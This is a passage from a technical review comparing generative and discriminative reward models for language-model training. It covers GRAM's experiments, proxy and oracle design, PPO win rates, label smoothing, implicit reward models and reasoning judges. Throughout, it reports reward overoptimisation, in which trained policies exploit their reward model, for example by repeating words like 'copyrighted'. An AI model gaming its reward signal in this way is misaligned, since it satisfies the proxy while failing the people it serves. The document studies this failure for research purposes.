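The first term is ordinary training on answers. The second trains the model to predict one answer from the prompt and a different answer, which Wang and colleagues expect to teach it how answers to the same prompt relate. Because this stage needs no preference labels, developers could generate pairs of answers in bulk. The second stage is the usual training on labelled pairs, with label smoothing.

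The 8B model scored 3.9 points lower on RewardBench without the first stage, and 1.9 points lower when only the term for the second answer was left out. The stage helped far more when labels were scarce. With 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries and no first stage, a reward model was 56.5 per cent accurate on summaries. A first stage on 100,000 general answer pairs raised this to 71.6 per cent, and one on 100,000 pairs of summaries to 74.7 per cent.

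In the main experiments, the "unlabelled" pairs came from Unified-Feedback with the labels hidden. GRAM therefore needed no new source of data, but it got an extra round of training that the discriminative models did not. Wang and colleagues did not test a scalar head on a backbone that had gone through the first stage, so GRAM's success can't be attributed to the generative format. As in the accuracy tests, the fair comparison is between the discriminative model and the plain generative one.

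### A proxy closely related to one of the pickers

The discriminative models' good proxy scores are hard to interpret because of how Wang and colleagues built the proxy. It has the same backbone, type of head and loss as the 8B discriminative picker, and both were trained on pairs from Unified-Feedback. The main difference is that the picker had ten times as many pairs. Two models this similar will tend to make the same mistakes. For example, if scalar heads trained on Unified-Feedback overrate numbered lists, the picker will choose an answer with a numbered list and the proxy will score it highly. The generative picker was also trained on Unified-Feedback, but its mistakes are less likely to match the proxy's.

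Suppose the discriminative picker chooses the longer of two candidate answers and the generative picker chooses the shorter. The invented numbers below show two ways the same scores could arise. Each proxy score is the answer's value to the people or models that labelled Unified-Feedback, plus any error that scalar heads share.

| Reason | Answer | Value to the labellers | Shared error | Proxy score | Oracle score |
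|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error | short | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Shared error | long | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Different preferences | short | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Different preferences | long | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Either way, the discriminative picker leads by 4 to 3 on the proxy and trails by 1 to 3 on the oracle. If the picker and the proxy share an error, the labellers would have preferred the short answer. The picker has then misjudged the preferences it trained on, and the proxy does not reveal this because it makes the same mistake. If the cause is instead a difference in preferences, the picker has judged its training preferences correctly, but the preferences behind the oracle differ from them. The published curves are compatible with both explanations. A generative proxy trained on the same 40,000 pairs would help to distinguish them, because it would be less likely to have the scalar heads'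 error.

Errors shared with the proxy can alone give a picker a large lead on it. Suppose the candidates' true value to the labellers has a variance of 1, and each picker and the proxy add a normally distributed error, also with a variance of 1. Both pickers then order 75 per cent of pairs correctly. Suppose also that the generative picker's errors are independent of the proxy's, while the discriminative picker shares half of its error variance with the proxy. The correlation with the proxy score is then 1/2 for the generative picker and 1.5/2, or 0.75, for the discriminative one. A picker's top choice from 244 candidates lies on average about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean of its own scores. On the proxy, the generative pick therefore averages 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4 standard deviations above the mean and the discriminative pick averages 2.1, although the two pickers are equally accurate.

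Some of the discriminative models' lead on the proxy may still be genuine. On held-out Unified-Feedback pairs, the 8B discriminative model was 2.5 points more accurate than the generative one. Those labels are better evidence than the proxy because they let us compare each reward model's choices with the preferences directly, rather than through a closely related model.

### Who labelled the oracle's training data

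Like the discriminative pickers, the oracle has a scalar head on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so it is more likely to share errors with them than with the generative pickers. Any shared errors should have helped the discriminative pickers on the oracle, but the generative model still came out ahead. Shared architecture therefore can't explain the generative model's lead, and may have made it look smaller than it was.

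The oracle's training data are a bigger worry. They come from a simulation framework that Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, built so that researchers could study RLHF without paying for human labels each time. Dubois and colleagues collected three kinds of preference label:

- Human labels came from 16 Mechanical Turk workers, whom the researchers selected from a pool of 34 because they agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 70 per cent of the time.
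- Simulated labels came from 13 annotators, each a different way of prompting an OpenAI model. The researchers flipped 25 per cent of these labels at random to imitate human inconsistency.
- A single GPT-4 prompt supplied a more consistent set.

Wang and colleagues don't specify whether the oracle was trained on human or simulated labels. If the labels were human, the oracle result is evidence that generative reward models transfer better to other people's preferences. If they were simulated, the oracle learned the preferences of language models prompted to compare two answers. A generative picker also compares two answers, so the oracle might share errors with generative reward models, much as the proxy does with discriminative ones.

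The choice of labels can determine whether a policy appears to improve. Dubois and colleagues trained a policy with PPO on the simulated labels. When simulated annotators compared its answers with those of an older OpenAI model, its win rate rose from 36.7 per cent before PPO to 46.8 per cent after. When people made the comparison, its win rate was 44 per cent before PPO and 43 per cent after. The two results differed even though simulated annotators agree with the human majority on single pairs 65 per cent of the time, almost as often as another person does (66 per cent).

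Wang and colleagues say the oracle measures quality accurately because AlpacaFarm's preferences are distributed alongside AlpacaEval 2, but the two datasets match less closely than that suggests. The labelled pairs answer instructions from the Alpaca dataset, while the 805 test instructions come from five other collections. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples wrote the labelled answers, but the candidates in the best-of-n experiment come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much stronger model. The oracle is therefore also judging unfamiliar answers. Those picked from 244 candidates are probably the least typical, so oracle error could explain part of the decline beyond a KL of 3.

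Length is a likely source of such error. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers and simulated annotators both preferred longer answers, and picking the best of 16 with a reward model trained on their preferences raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. An oracle that learned from these labels probably rewards length too, and the best-of-n scores aren't corrected for length.

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment without the change of preferences. It follows the design of Gao and colleagues, in which the oracle itself labels the training pairs. The oracle was a 7B reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback, and it labelled 20,000 pairs for training the proxies. Because the proxies were trained on the oracle's own preferences, a falling oracle score could only come from errors in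 the proxy.

Yang and colleagues selected from up to 405 candidates, which corresponds to a KL of about 5, and the oracle scores of some baselines flattened or fell beyond a KL of 4. With a 7B backbone, selecting with a plain scalar-head reward model raised the oracle score by only 0.5, while adding a text-generation loss to the reward model's training increased the gain to 1.5. Wang and colleagues later used the same approach in their regularised discriminative model. Every reward model used for selection had a scalar head, so the experiment can't show whether generative or discriminative models do better. But it makes overoptimisation a plausible cause of at least part of the decline in the GRAM curves, and it shows that discriminative models can differ greatly from one another.

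### PPO runs and win rates

Wang and colleagues also used their reward models to train a policy. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on example answers, then ran PPO on AlpacaFarm's instructions. To get a reward from a generative reward model, they again needed a reference answer. This time they used the policy's own greedy answer, made by taking the most probable token at each step. The reward was the probability that a sampled answer beat the greedy one.

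The baselines' oracle scores started to fall early in training while their proxy scores rose. With GRAM as the reward model, both scores rose. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4 compare the trained policies' answers with a fixed baseline system's on AlpacaEval. The same group repeated the experiment with more data in *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025), giving the plain discriminative and generative models about a million labelled pairs each from several collections. The starting policy had the same win rates in both sets of runs.

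| Reward model used for PPO | Labelled pairs | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | none | 4.56 | 3.08 |
| Discriminative, with added text loss | 400,000 | 5.32 | 4.13 |
| Generative, plain | 400,000 | 6.75 | 5.80 |
| Generative, embeddings frozen | 400,000 | 8.01 | 7.82 |
| Generative, with label smoothing | 400,000 | 8.82 | 7.94 |
| GRAM | 400,000 | 12.63 | 11.12 |
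| Discriminative, plain | 1 million | 10.22 | 7.36 |
| Generative, plain | 1 million | 11.62 | 10.24 |

GRAM's 12.63 per cent is more than twice the regularised discriminative model's 5.32, but switching from the discriminative to the plain generative model adds only 1.4 points of that difference. With 805 prompts, 1.4 points is about 1.2 standard errors if we treat the two win rates as independent, so it could easily be chance. GRAM's lead over the plain generative model is 5.9 points, or about four standard errors. Freezing the generative model's embeddings, a minor change to its training, added nearly as much as switching formats did.

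The million-pair runs give almost the same difference, 1.4 points in favour of the generative model. Combined, the two raw differences are still only about 1.5 standard errors. The length-controlled rates, which adjust for GPT-4's tendency to favour longer answers, give the generative models larger leads of 1.7 and 2.9 points. But the two million-pair models also had different learning rates. The generative model's was 0.000003, less than a third of the discriminative model's 0.00001, and the lower rate may have preserved more of what the backbone had already learned.

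The larger and more varied set of labels mattered much more than the format. The discriminative win rate rose from 5.32 to 10.22, even though the later model lacked the added text loss, and the plain generative win rate rose from 6.75 to 11.62. Each gain is more than three times the gap between the formats. A plain discriminative model with a million pairs also beat every generative model with 400,000 pairs except GRAM.

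The PPO runs have a confound that best-of-n lacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may be more effective to reward an answer for beating a reference than for its quality alone, since earlier work found that rewards of this type make PPO more stable. If so, some of the generative models' advantage comes from the reference and not from better judgement. A discriminative model can use a reference too. Its scores for the sampled answer and the greedy answer give

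σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref))

which is the Bradley-Terry probability that the sampled answer wins, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as the generative reward. The comparison needs a discriminative run with this reward, and neither paper reports one.

The choice of checkpoint may also have affected the win rates. Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and kept the one with the best reward score on validation prompts, but did not specify which model produced that score. If it was the reward model used in training, this rule would tend to select a late checkpoint, because that model's score usually keeps rising after the oracle score starts to fall. A reward model that guided the policy well for the first few hundred steps could then have a poor win rate. This matters because early stopping is one of the simplest defences against overoptimisation. In Gao and colleagues' PPO experiments,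 the KL penalty had much the same effect on the oracle score as early stopping.

Wang and colleagues also print some of the trained policies' answers, which show what exploiting a reward model can look like. Asked for a verse of a pop song, the policy trained with the plain discriminative model keeps repeating a few words of the chorus. The policy trained with the regularised discriminative model declines on copyright grounds and then keeps repeating the word "copyrighted". The policy trained with the frozen-embedding generative model breaks down in the same way, repeating "is". A few selected examples can't show how common such failures are, but both formats evidently had weaknesses that PPO could exploit.

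The later paper includes a best-of-n test that needs no learned oracle because it uses tasks with checkable answers. The tasks come from PPE, the benchmark introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. The plain generative model had scored 79.2 per cent on RM-Bench, ahead of the discriminative model's 76.0, but Wang and colleagues report that it did significantly worse when picking from many candidates. They put this down to severe overfitting to the labelled data, the kind of weakness that the first GRAM paper had attributed mainly to discriminative models.

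## Experiments on the causes of the gap

In the GRAM experiments, plain discriminative models were about 6 points less accurate than plain generative ones on RewardBench, but the two kinds of model differed in several ways at once. The discriminative models had a scalar head that started from random weights, and they processed one answer at a time. The generative models used an output layer from pretraining and processed both answers together. To find out which difference matters, researchers have to change one of them and retrain, which they have done for some of the proposed causes but not for all.

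### A new head on pretrained features

A pretrained backbone turns text into hidden states, the vectors from which its output layer predicts the next token. A scalar head with weights u takes the hidden state h at the end of an answer and returns the inner product u·h as the reward. Gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the preferred answer's hidden state in the direction of u and the rejected answer's in the opposite direction. Because u is random at the start of training, these updates initially shift the hidden states along an arbitrary direction. The shift is largest for text like the training pairs, and the head learns to fit the shifted states, so it fits other text badly because those hidden states have changed less.

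A label-token judge's logit gap is also an inner product, (U_A − U_B)·h, where h is the hidden state and U_A and U_B are the output layer's weights for "A" and "B". U_A − U_B is already meaningful after pretraining, so training should change the hidden states less.

Research on image classifiers suggests that training a backbone can damage its general features while fitting the training distribution, and Yang and colleagues tested this idea on reward models by freezing the backbone. With 8,000 training pairs and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma backbone, a model with only its head trained scored 68.8 per cent on HHH-Alignment, while one with its backbone also trained scored 65.1. On pairs like those in the training data, the frozen backbone scored 62.2 per cent and the trained one 66.1. These results fit the idea, but the evidence is thin. The two models tied on MT-Bench, a set of human judgements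 of chat answers, and with 40,000 pairs the model with the trained backbone scored higher on all three tests.

Their remedy keeps the original output layer beside the scalar head, so that both use the same hidden states, and trains on a weighted sum of two losses:

L = (1 − α) L_BT + α L_text, with L_text = −log σ(β log π(y_a | x))

The second loss rewards the model for giving the preferred answer a high probability, so the hidden states have to stay useful for writing text. This loss needs only a small weight α, which is 0.001 when the scalar head is a single linear layer. Yang and colleagues call the result GRM, for "generalizable reward model", though it is a discriminative model. The table gives the RewardBench accuracy of GRM, a plain scalar-head model and two other variants, all trained on pairs from Unified-Feedback.

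| Backbone | Training pairs | Plain | Average of three models | Label smoothing | Text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 70.6 | 71.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 61.1 | 69.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | 68.2 | 69.3 | 72.1 | 78.3 |

On the Mistral backbone, cutting the training data from 400,000 pairs to 40,000 lowered the plain model's accuracy from 76.3 to 68.2 per cent, but the model trained with the text loss fell only from 79.5 to 78.3. A scalar head trained with the text loss on 40,000 pairs was therefore more accurate than a plain one trained on 400,000. Averaging three models with different random seeds, and so different initial heads, helped much less than adding the text loss.

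The text loss improves accuracy, but it isn't clear that it does so by protecting features. About 6 of the 10 points it adds on Mistral with 40,000 pairs come from reasoning prompts, where accuracy rose from 57.9 to 82.5 per cent. Label smoothing, which does nothing to preserve text generation, raised accuracy on the same prompts to 79.7 per cent. The text loss also trains on the preferred answers, which may teach the backbone about the preferences themselves. When Yang and colleagues applied the loss to ordinary pretraining text instead, it worked as well as with the preferred answers at 400,000 pairs, but less well at 40,000. If protection were the whole benefit, pretraining text should have worked about as well as the preferred answers at both sizes.

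The same loss had mixed results for Wang and colleagues, raising RewardBench accuracy from 74.1 to 77.4 per cent at 8B but lowering it from 72.8 to 71.2 at 3B. They did not reproduce the large gain on reasoning prompts, where accuracy rose from 67.4 to 69.5 per cent at 8B and fell from 61.1 to 56.5 at 3B. Small size alone can't explain the failure, because the 2B Gemma model had benefited. The training settings may explain it. Yang and colleagues trained for two epochs in batches of 16, while Wang and colleagues trained for one epoch in batches of 256, so there were 32 times fewer updates that could disturb the features. The weight on the text loss also matters, and Yang and colleagues found that even 0.1 was too high.

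Wang and colleagues also trained models with a frozen backbone on 400,000 pairs. At 8B, the frozen model scored 74.9 per cent on RewardBench, slightly above the fully trained model's 74.1. At 3B, it scored 70.5, below the fully trained model's 72.8. Both remedies therefore helped the larger model and hurt the smaller one. The simplest reading is that training did some damage to the 8B backbone's features and little to the 3B backbone's. Yet the generative model's lead over the plain discriminative one was nearly the same at both sizes, 5.9 points at 8B and 6.0 at 3B. A damaged backbone probably didn't cause the lead at 3B.

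### Margins that keep growing

Another proposed cause is overconfidence. Let m be the margin by which a model favours the labelled answer, measured as the difference between two scores for a scalar head or between two logits for a label-token judge. The Bradley-Terry loss −log σ(m) has slope −σ(−m), which is negative for every m, so training keeps widening the margin even after the model orders a pair correctly.

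Label smoothing stops this. It gives the wrong label a target probability of ε, so the loss becomes

L(m) = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

Since σ(−m) = e^(−m) σ(m), we can replace log σ(−m) with log σ(m) − m. The two logarithms then combine:

L(m) = −log σ(m) + εm

This is Wang and colleagues' identity for the smoothed loss, in which each unit of margin costs ε. Its slope is ε − σ(−m), which is zero when σ(−m) = ε, or

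m* = ln((1 − ε)/ε)

The best margin is ln 9, about 2.2, for ε = 0.1 and ln 99, about 4.6, for ε = 0.01. The slope of the loss rises steadily with the margin m, so there is only one minimum. At ε = 0.1, the loss is 0.33 at the best margin and 0.51 at a margin of 5, although a model with a margin of 5 predicts which answer the labeller preferred just as accurately.

A wide margin doesn't reduce accuracy by itself, since doubling every score doubles every margin without changing the order of any pair. Training to widen the margin can still hurt generalisation, because it may strengthen any cue that separates the training pairs, including cues that are uninformative on other data. We therefore need to test whether smoothing improves generalisation.

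Label smoothing helps generative models a little. Wang and colleagues compare vanilla smoothing with a two-label version that moves probability only between "A" and "B"; the identity applies to the two-label version. On the plain 3B judge, two-label smoothing raised RewardBench accuracy from 78.8 to 80.2 per cent, while vanilla smoothing raised it to 79.0. On the full GRAM model of the same size, two-label smoothing added 1.5 points.

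The 8B GRAM model was most accurate on familiar pairs with ε near 0.01 (71.9 per cent). With ε = 0.1, its accuracy on those pairs was 70.4 per cent, but it achieved its best RewardBench score, 85.1 per cent. The larger ε limits the margin more tightly, which slightly reduced the fit to the training preferences but improved transfer. Wang and colleagues used these results to choose 0.1, so the RewardBench score is slightly inflated.

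The same smoothing applies to a scalar head if r(x, y_a) − r(x, y_b) replaces m. But GRAM's main table includes a smoothed generative model and no smoothed discriminative one, so we can't tell from it how much of GRAM's lead over scalar heads would disappear if they were trained with the smoothed loss too.

Yang and colleagues trained smoothed scalar heads, with ε = 0.1, and the results were mixed. In the table above, smoothing changes RewardBench accuracy by +2.4, −3.4, 0 and +3.9 points. On the Gemma backbone it also slightly lowered accuracy on familiar pairs and on HHH-Alignment at both data sizes. However, the smoothing formula in their appendix has the same score difference in both terms. Taken literally, it would multiply the Bradley-Terry loss by 0.8 and put no limit on the margin. That is probably a misprint, but if the code matches it, these runs did not test smoothing.

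Unlimited margins are a poor explanation for the gap between the plain models. The plain generative judge was also trained without smoothing, so its loss rewarded wider margins in the same way, yet it still led the plain discriminative model by 6 points.

### Reading both answers at once

Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation. They think a capable backbone can easily overfit with a scalar head, because the head maps one answer to one number under a strong training signal. A label-token judge reads an instruction and two answers in a single sequence. They describe its training examples as noisier and more varied, and suggest that this harder task forces the model to learn something more general.

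The accuracy results fit the idea, and the same pattern appeared when Wang and colleagues trained on 40,000 pairs instead of 400,000. But the results also fit other explanations. Reading two answers together may make judging easier rather than harder. Given two solutions to an equation that end in different values, a model that reads both can look for the line where they diverge, whereas a scalar head has to give each solution a score that can be compared with the score of any other. The generative model's lower accuracy on familiar pairs could also mean that one epoch was too short for it to learn the new task, which would do little to explain why it transfers better.

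GRAM's comparison does not include the two models needed to test the idea: a scalar head that reads both answers, and a judge that reads one answer and replies "Yes" or "No".

### Where the reward is read from

Razin and colleagues trained a "Yes" judge in a study of why implicit reward models often generalise worse than scalar heads trained in the same way. An implicit model takes its reward from the probability of writing the answer.

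Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. This contradicts a popular explanation of the gap, that the implicit model has the harder job because it must learn both. The model can reward every correct answer by at least δ more than every incorrect one without making correct answers more than e^(δ/β) times as probable as they were under the reference model. With δ = 0.3 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 20, so a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a correct answer need not rise above one in 50 million.

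They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 1,000 ten-point graphs, each with a valid route paired with an invalid one. On new graphs, the implicit model picked the valid route 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 98.0 per cent for a scalar head. When asked to write a route itself, the implicit model produced no valid ones, even for the graphs it had trained on.

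Their own explanation comes from working out what one training step does to the reward of some other answer. To keep the algebra manageable, they hold the hidden states fixed and train only the output weights. For a scalar head, a step on a pair with hidden states h₊ (preferred) and h₋ (rejected) changes the reward of an answer with hidden state h by

Δr = ηg · h·(h₊ − h₋)

where η is the learning rate and g = σ(r₋ − r₊) is a positive number that shrinks as the model learns the pair. The words of the answer matter only through its hidden state. If the backbone gives two paraphrases similar hidden states, raising the reward of one raises the reward of the other.

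An implicit model's reward is a sum over tokens, and so is the change. Each token v in the new answer meets each token w in the training answer, and the inner product of their contexts' hidden states is multiplied by

ρ = 1[v = w] − p(v) − q(w) + Σ_t p(t)q(t)

Here p is the model's next-token distribution at w's position in the training answer, q is the one at v's position in the new answer, and 1[v = w] is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise. Terms from the preferred answer are added and those from the rejected answer are subtracted. Suppose the model gives "yes" and "sure" probability 0.5 each in both contexts, and the preferred answer contains "yes". If the new answer also has "yes", ρ = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. If it has "sure", ρ = −0.5. So when the contexts are similar, training the model to reward "yes" lowers its reward for "sure", even though the two words mean the same thing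 there.

In a simplified setting with one-token answers, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model has exactly 50 per cent accuracy on tokens it never saw in training, while a scalar head can do better if the hidden states are well organised. A "Yes" judge uses the same output token for every answer, so its reward changes mainly through the hidden states, as a scalar head's does.

A small experiment shows the effect clearly. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and training rewarded four ways of agreeing over four ways of disagreeing. On new wordings of the same replies, scalar heads and "Yes" judges were right every time, while the implicit models were right about 2 per cent of the time. The implicit models had learned to rank the new wordings backwards, rather than merely failing to learn about them, which can happen when ρ is negative.

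The larger experiments trained all the weights of six backbones with 1 to 8 billion parameters and averaged the results over three seeds. Training used either 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 from RewardMATH, a collection of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 paraphrased and translated the UltraFeedback test answers. Each test has 200 pairs.

| Trained on | Tested on | Scalar head | "Yes" judge | Implicit |
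|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, held out | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | the same, paraphrased | 68.7 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback | the same, in French | 64.5 | 66.0 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback | the same, in Spanish | 66.2 | 67.2 | 61.2 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4 | 56.5 | 59.3 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 78.6 | 83.0 |
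| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, held out | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 91.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | 48.7 | 54.0 | 47.5 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 64.5 | 74.0 |

The implicit models do worst under paraphrase and translation, as the theory predicts. But after training on chat, they beat both other types by more than 20 points on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, and they lead on code regardless of training set. Razin and colleagues do not establish why. They did rule out two other explanations for the overall pattern on Llama-3.1-8B. The pattern remained when the scalar head used the average of all the answer's hidden states, and also when the implicit model dropped its reference model.

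The scalar head and the "Yes" judge are the more useful pair for comparing discriminative and generative models. Both score one answer at a time from a final hidden state. The scalar head starts from random weights and trains with the Bradley-Terry loss, while the judge starts from a pretrained output layer and trains on separate "Yes" and "No" targets. If a random head or a numerical output caused GRAM's 6-point gap, the judge should have done clearly better on unfamiliar pairs.

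After training on chat, the "Yes" judge generalised no better than the scalar head. On paraphrased and translated answers, the judge averaged 66.6 per cent and the scalar head 66.5. On mathematics and code, the judge averaged 61.6 per cent and the scalar head 62.1. The judge was also 3.8 points behind on familiar pairs. The generative models in GRAM were similarly behind on familiar pairs, but they led elsewhere.

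Training on mathematics gave a different result. The scalar heads dropped to slightly below chance on chat pairs, much as the Bradley-Terry model that Mahan and colleagues trained on UltraInteract fell below chance on new reasoning prompts. The "Yes" judges scored 5 to 7 points higher than the scalar heads on the chat pairs and their paraphrases and translations, but these are four versions of the same 200 pairs, so they are little more than one test. A pretrained output layer may therefore offer some protection when the training data are narrow, although the "Yes" judges scored 7 points below the scalar heads on RewardBench mathematics.

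The protection might help less in training a policy than the accuracy suggests. On those chat pairs, the "Yes" judge's rewards for two answers to the same prompt differed by only 0.33 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.88 for the scalar head. Razin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that reinforcement learning is slow when rewards barely vary.

The small scale of these experiments is a reason for caution. The models trained for five epochs on at most 2,000 pairs, and by the end they ordered more than 99 per cent of those pairs correctly. Wang and colleagues trained for one epoch on 400,000 pairs. A difference that is absent in one setting could appear in the other.

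*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on implicit models with more training data. Scalar-head and implicit models with 2 and 7 billion parameters were trained on three preference collections, and each model was tested on the other collections. The scalar-head models did better in 52 per cent of runs on familiar pairs, where neither type had an advantage, and in 95 per cent of runs on unfamiliar pairs. Across the unfamiliar settings, the implicit models' accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower in the worst case.

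Lin and colleagues then changed the prompts and the answers separately. In one test they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and evaluated on news articles. In another they kept UltraFeedback's prompts and had newer models write the answers. The implicit model did worse both times. The result on news articles counts against a simple rule that implicit models generalise poorly to new wording but adequately to new subjects, since the subject changed there too.

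The implicit reward model's weakness also affected policies trained on its labels. Lin and colleagues trained a 2B Gemma model with repeated rounds of DPO, in which a reward model labels new answers for the next round. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval had risen from 10.1 per cent to 13.9 per cent with a scalar-head reward model and to 11.1 per cent with an implicit one.

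### Discriminative form or training recipe

Implicit reward models are more sensitive to exact wording than either judges or scalar heads, so this sensitivity is not a reason to prefer a judge to a scalar head.

Margins grow because of the training recipe. Generative and discriminative models share the loss that causes this growth, and one extra term limits it in both. The damage from a new head is partly due to the model's form, because a scalar head needs a layer that pretraining didn't supply. But the amount of damage depends on the recipe, including how much data is used, how many updates are made, and whether training also includes a text loss. In the GRAM experiments, adding the text loss closed just over half of the gap at 8B and none of it at 3B.

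Something else must explain the rest of the gap. Razin and colleagues' results make the type of output an unlikely cause, at least when the training data are varied. The remaining candidate is whether the model reads the answers separately or together, which none of these studies tested directly. The case for it relies on ruling out the other candidates and on combining experiments whose training sets differ in size by a factor of 200. It also isn't strictly a difference between discriminative and generative models, because a scalar head can be placed on a backbone that has read both answers. If such a model, trained on the same 400,000 pairs, matched the plain generative judge on RewardBench, then much of the apparent weakness of discriminative models would be due to scoring answers one at a time.

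## Reasoning and non-reasoning judges under a gpt-oss-120b oracle

The PPO runs in the GRAM experiments compared scalar heads with judges that give a label immediately. Experiments published in March 2026 instead trained policies against two kinds of generative reward model, answer-only (non-reasoning) judges and reasoning judges. The oracle was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers did not test a scalar-head model, so the results don't show whether discriminative models do better than generative ones. They are still relevant because the answer-only judge closely resembles a scalar head.

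### Training the judges and the policies

The design follows Gao and colleagues but replaces their scalar-head oracle with a language model. The oracle, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to user instructions on a scale of 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict those scores. Three policies then trained against these smaller judges: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Throughout training, the researchers scored each policy's answers to test prompts with both the judge it was training against (the proxy) and the oracle.

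The policies trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. It rescales every reward r by the mean and standard deviation of its group:

(r − mean) / standard deviation

In a group of two answers, rewards of 8.90 and 8.98 therefore have the same effect as rewards of 3 and 8. A policy that already scores near the maximum with its judge keeps changing in response to tiny score differences, which makes this a severe test of a reward model.

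The answer-only judge reads an instruction and one answer, and predicts the score as its first token. Its reward is the expected value of that prediction:

r(x, y) = 0·p(0) + 1·p(1) + … + 9·p(9)

If the judge gives a 6 a probability of 0.2, a 7 a probability of 0.5 and an 8 a probability of 0.3, the reward is 7.1. Like a scalar-head model, this judge scores one answer at a time, writes no reasoning and can return any value within its range. Unlike a scalar-head model, it uses the pretrained output layer, has a maximum reward of 9 and is trained on scores instead of pairs. Razin and colleagues' "Yes" judge is built similarly, and after training on chat it generalised about as well as a scalar head.

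The answer-only judges learned by ordinary fine-tuning on the oracle's scores. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b had written before each score, a step called distillation. They then trained with GRPO, which rewarded them for agreeing with the oracle's verdict.

### Similar agreement, different policies

On a fixed test set, the fine-tuned reasoning and answer-only judges agreed with the oracle about equally well. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 100 for perfect agreement. The 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge scored 87.8, between the reasoning judges with 4 billion parameters (85.9) and 8 billion (89.3). Before fine-tuning, the 14B model had scored 41.7.

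Policies trained against the two kinds of judge behaved very differently. With answer-only judges, most policies eventually received the maximum reward of 9 from their judge, but their oracle scores all showed severe overoptimisation by the end of training. This held for all three policies and for judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger judges generally delayed the decline in oracle score and allowed a higher peak.

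A KL penalty didn't prevent the decline either, in line with Gao and colleagues' results. The researchers tried penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with the 14B answer-only judge and the Llama policy, and the policy overoptimised at all of them. Stopping early would have helped, but a developer needs something like the oracle to know when to stop.

The policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also eventually received almost full marks from their judges, but their oracle scores kept rising. The rise was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then accelerated sharply, so a shorter experiment would have missed most of it. The oracle scores of policies trained against the 1.7B reasoning judge eventually fell, but they peaked higher and fell less severely than those of policies trained against an answer-only judge of the same size.

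### Learning from the oracle's reasoning

The reasoning judges had been trained on the oracle's reasoning as well as its scores, an advantage the answer-only judges lacked. To test how much this mattered, the researchers trained 4B and 8B reasoning judges with GRPO alone. These judges wrote out reasoning before scoring but had not been trained on the oracle's. Policies trained against them overoptimised in much the same way as those trained against answer-only judges.

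| Judge | Agreement with oracle | Policies' oracle scores |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14B | 87.8 | declined severely |
| Answer-only, 14B, with oracle's criteria | 89.7 | declined severely |
| Reasoning, 4B, GRPO alone | 85.1 | declined severely |
| Reasoning, 8B, GRPO alone | 86.0 | declined severely |
| Reasoning, 4B, distillation and GRPO | 85.9 | kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, distillation and GRPO | 89.3 | kept rising |

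Writing out reasoning was therefore not enough to keep the oracle score rising. This qualification matters because *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that answer-only judges usually did better in creative writing. Agreement with the oracle on a fixed test set was also a poor predictor of how policies would score after training. The 8B judge trained with GRPO alone and the distilled 4B judge differ by less than 0.1 points in agreement, yet oracle scores collapsed for the policies trained against one and not for those trained against the other. Two judges with equal agreement on the test set can differ greatly on the unfamiliar answers that a policy produces as it trains.

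The second row of the table is for an answer-only judge that received the oracle's standards but not its reasoning. For each instruction, gpt-oss-120b wrote a list of evaluation criteria, which the judge received both during its own training and while scoring the policy. The criteria raised the untrained 14B model's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 and the fine-tuned judge's from 87.8 to 89.7, slightly above the best reasoning judge, but the policies still overoptimised.

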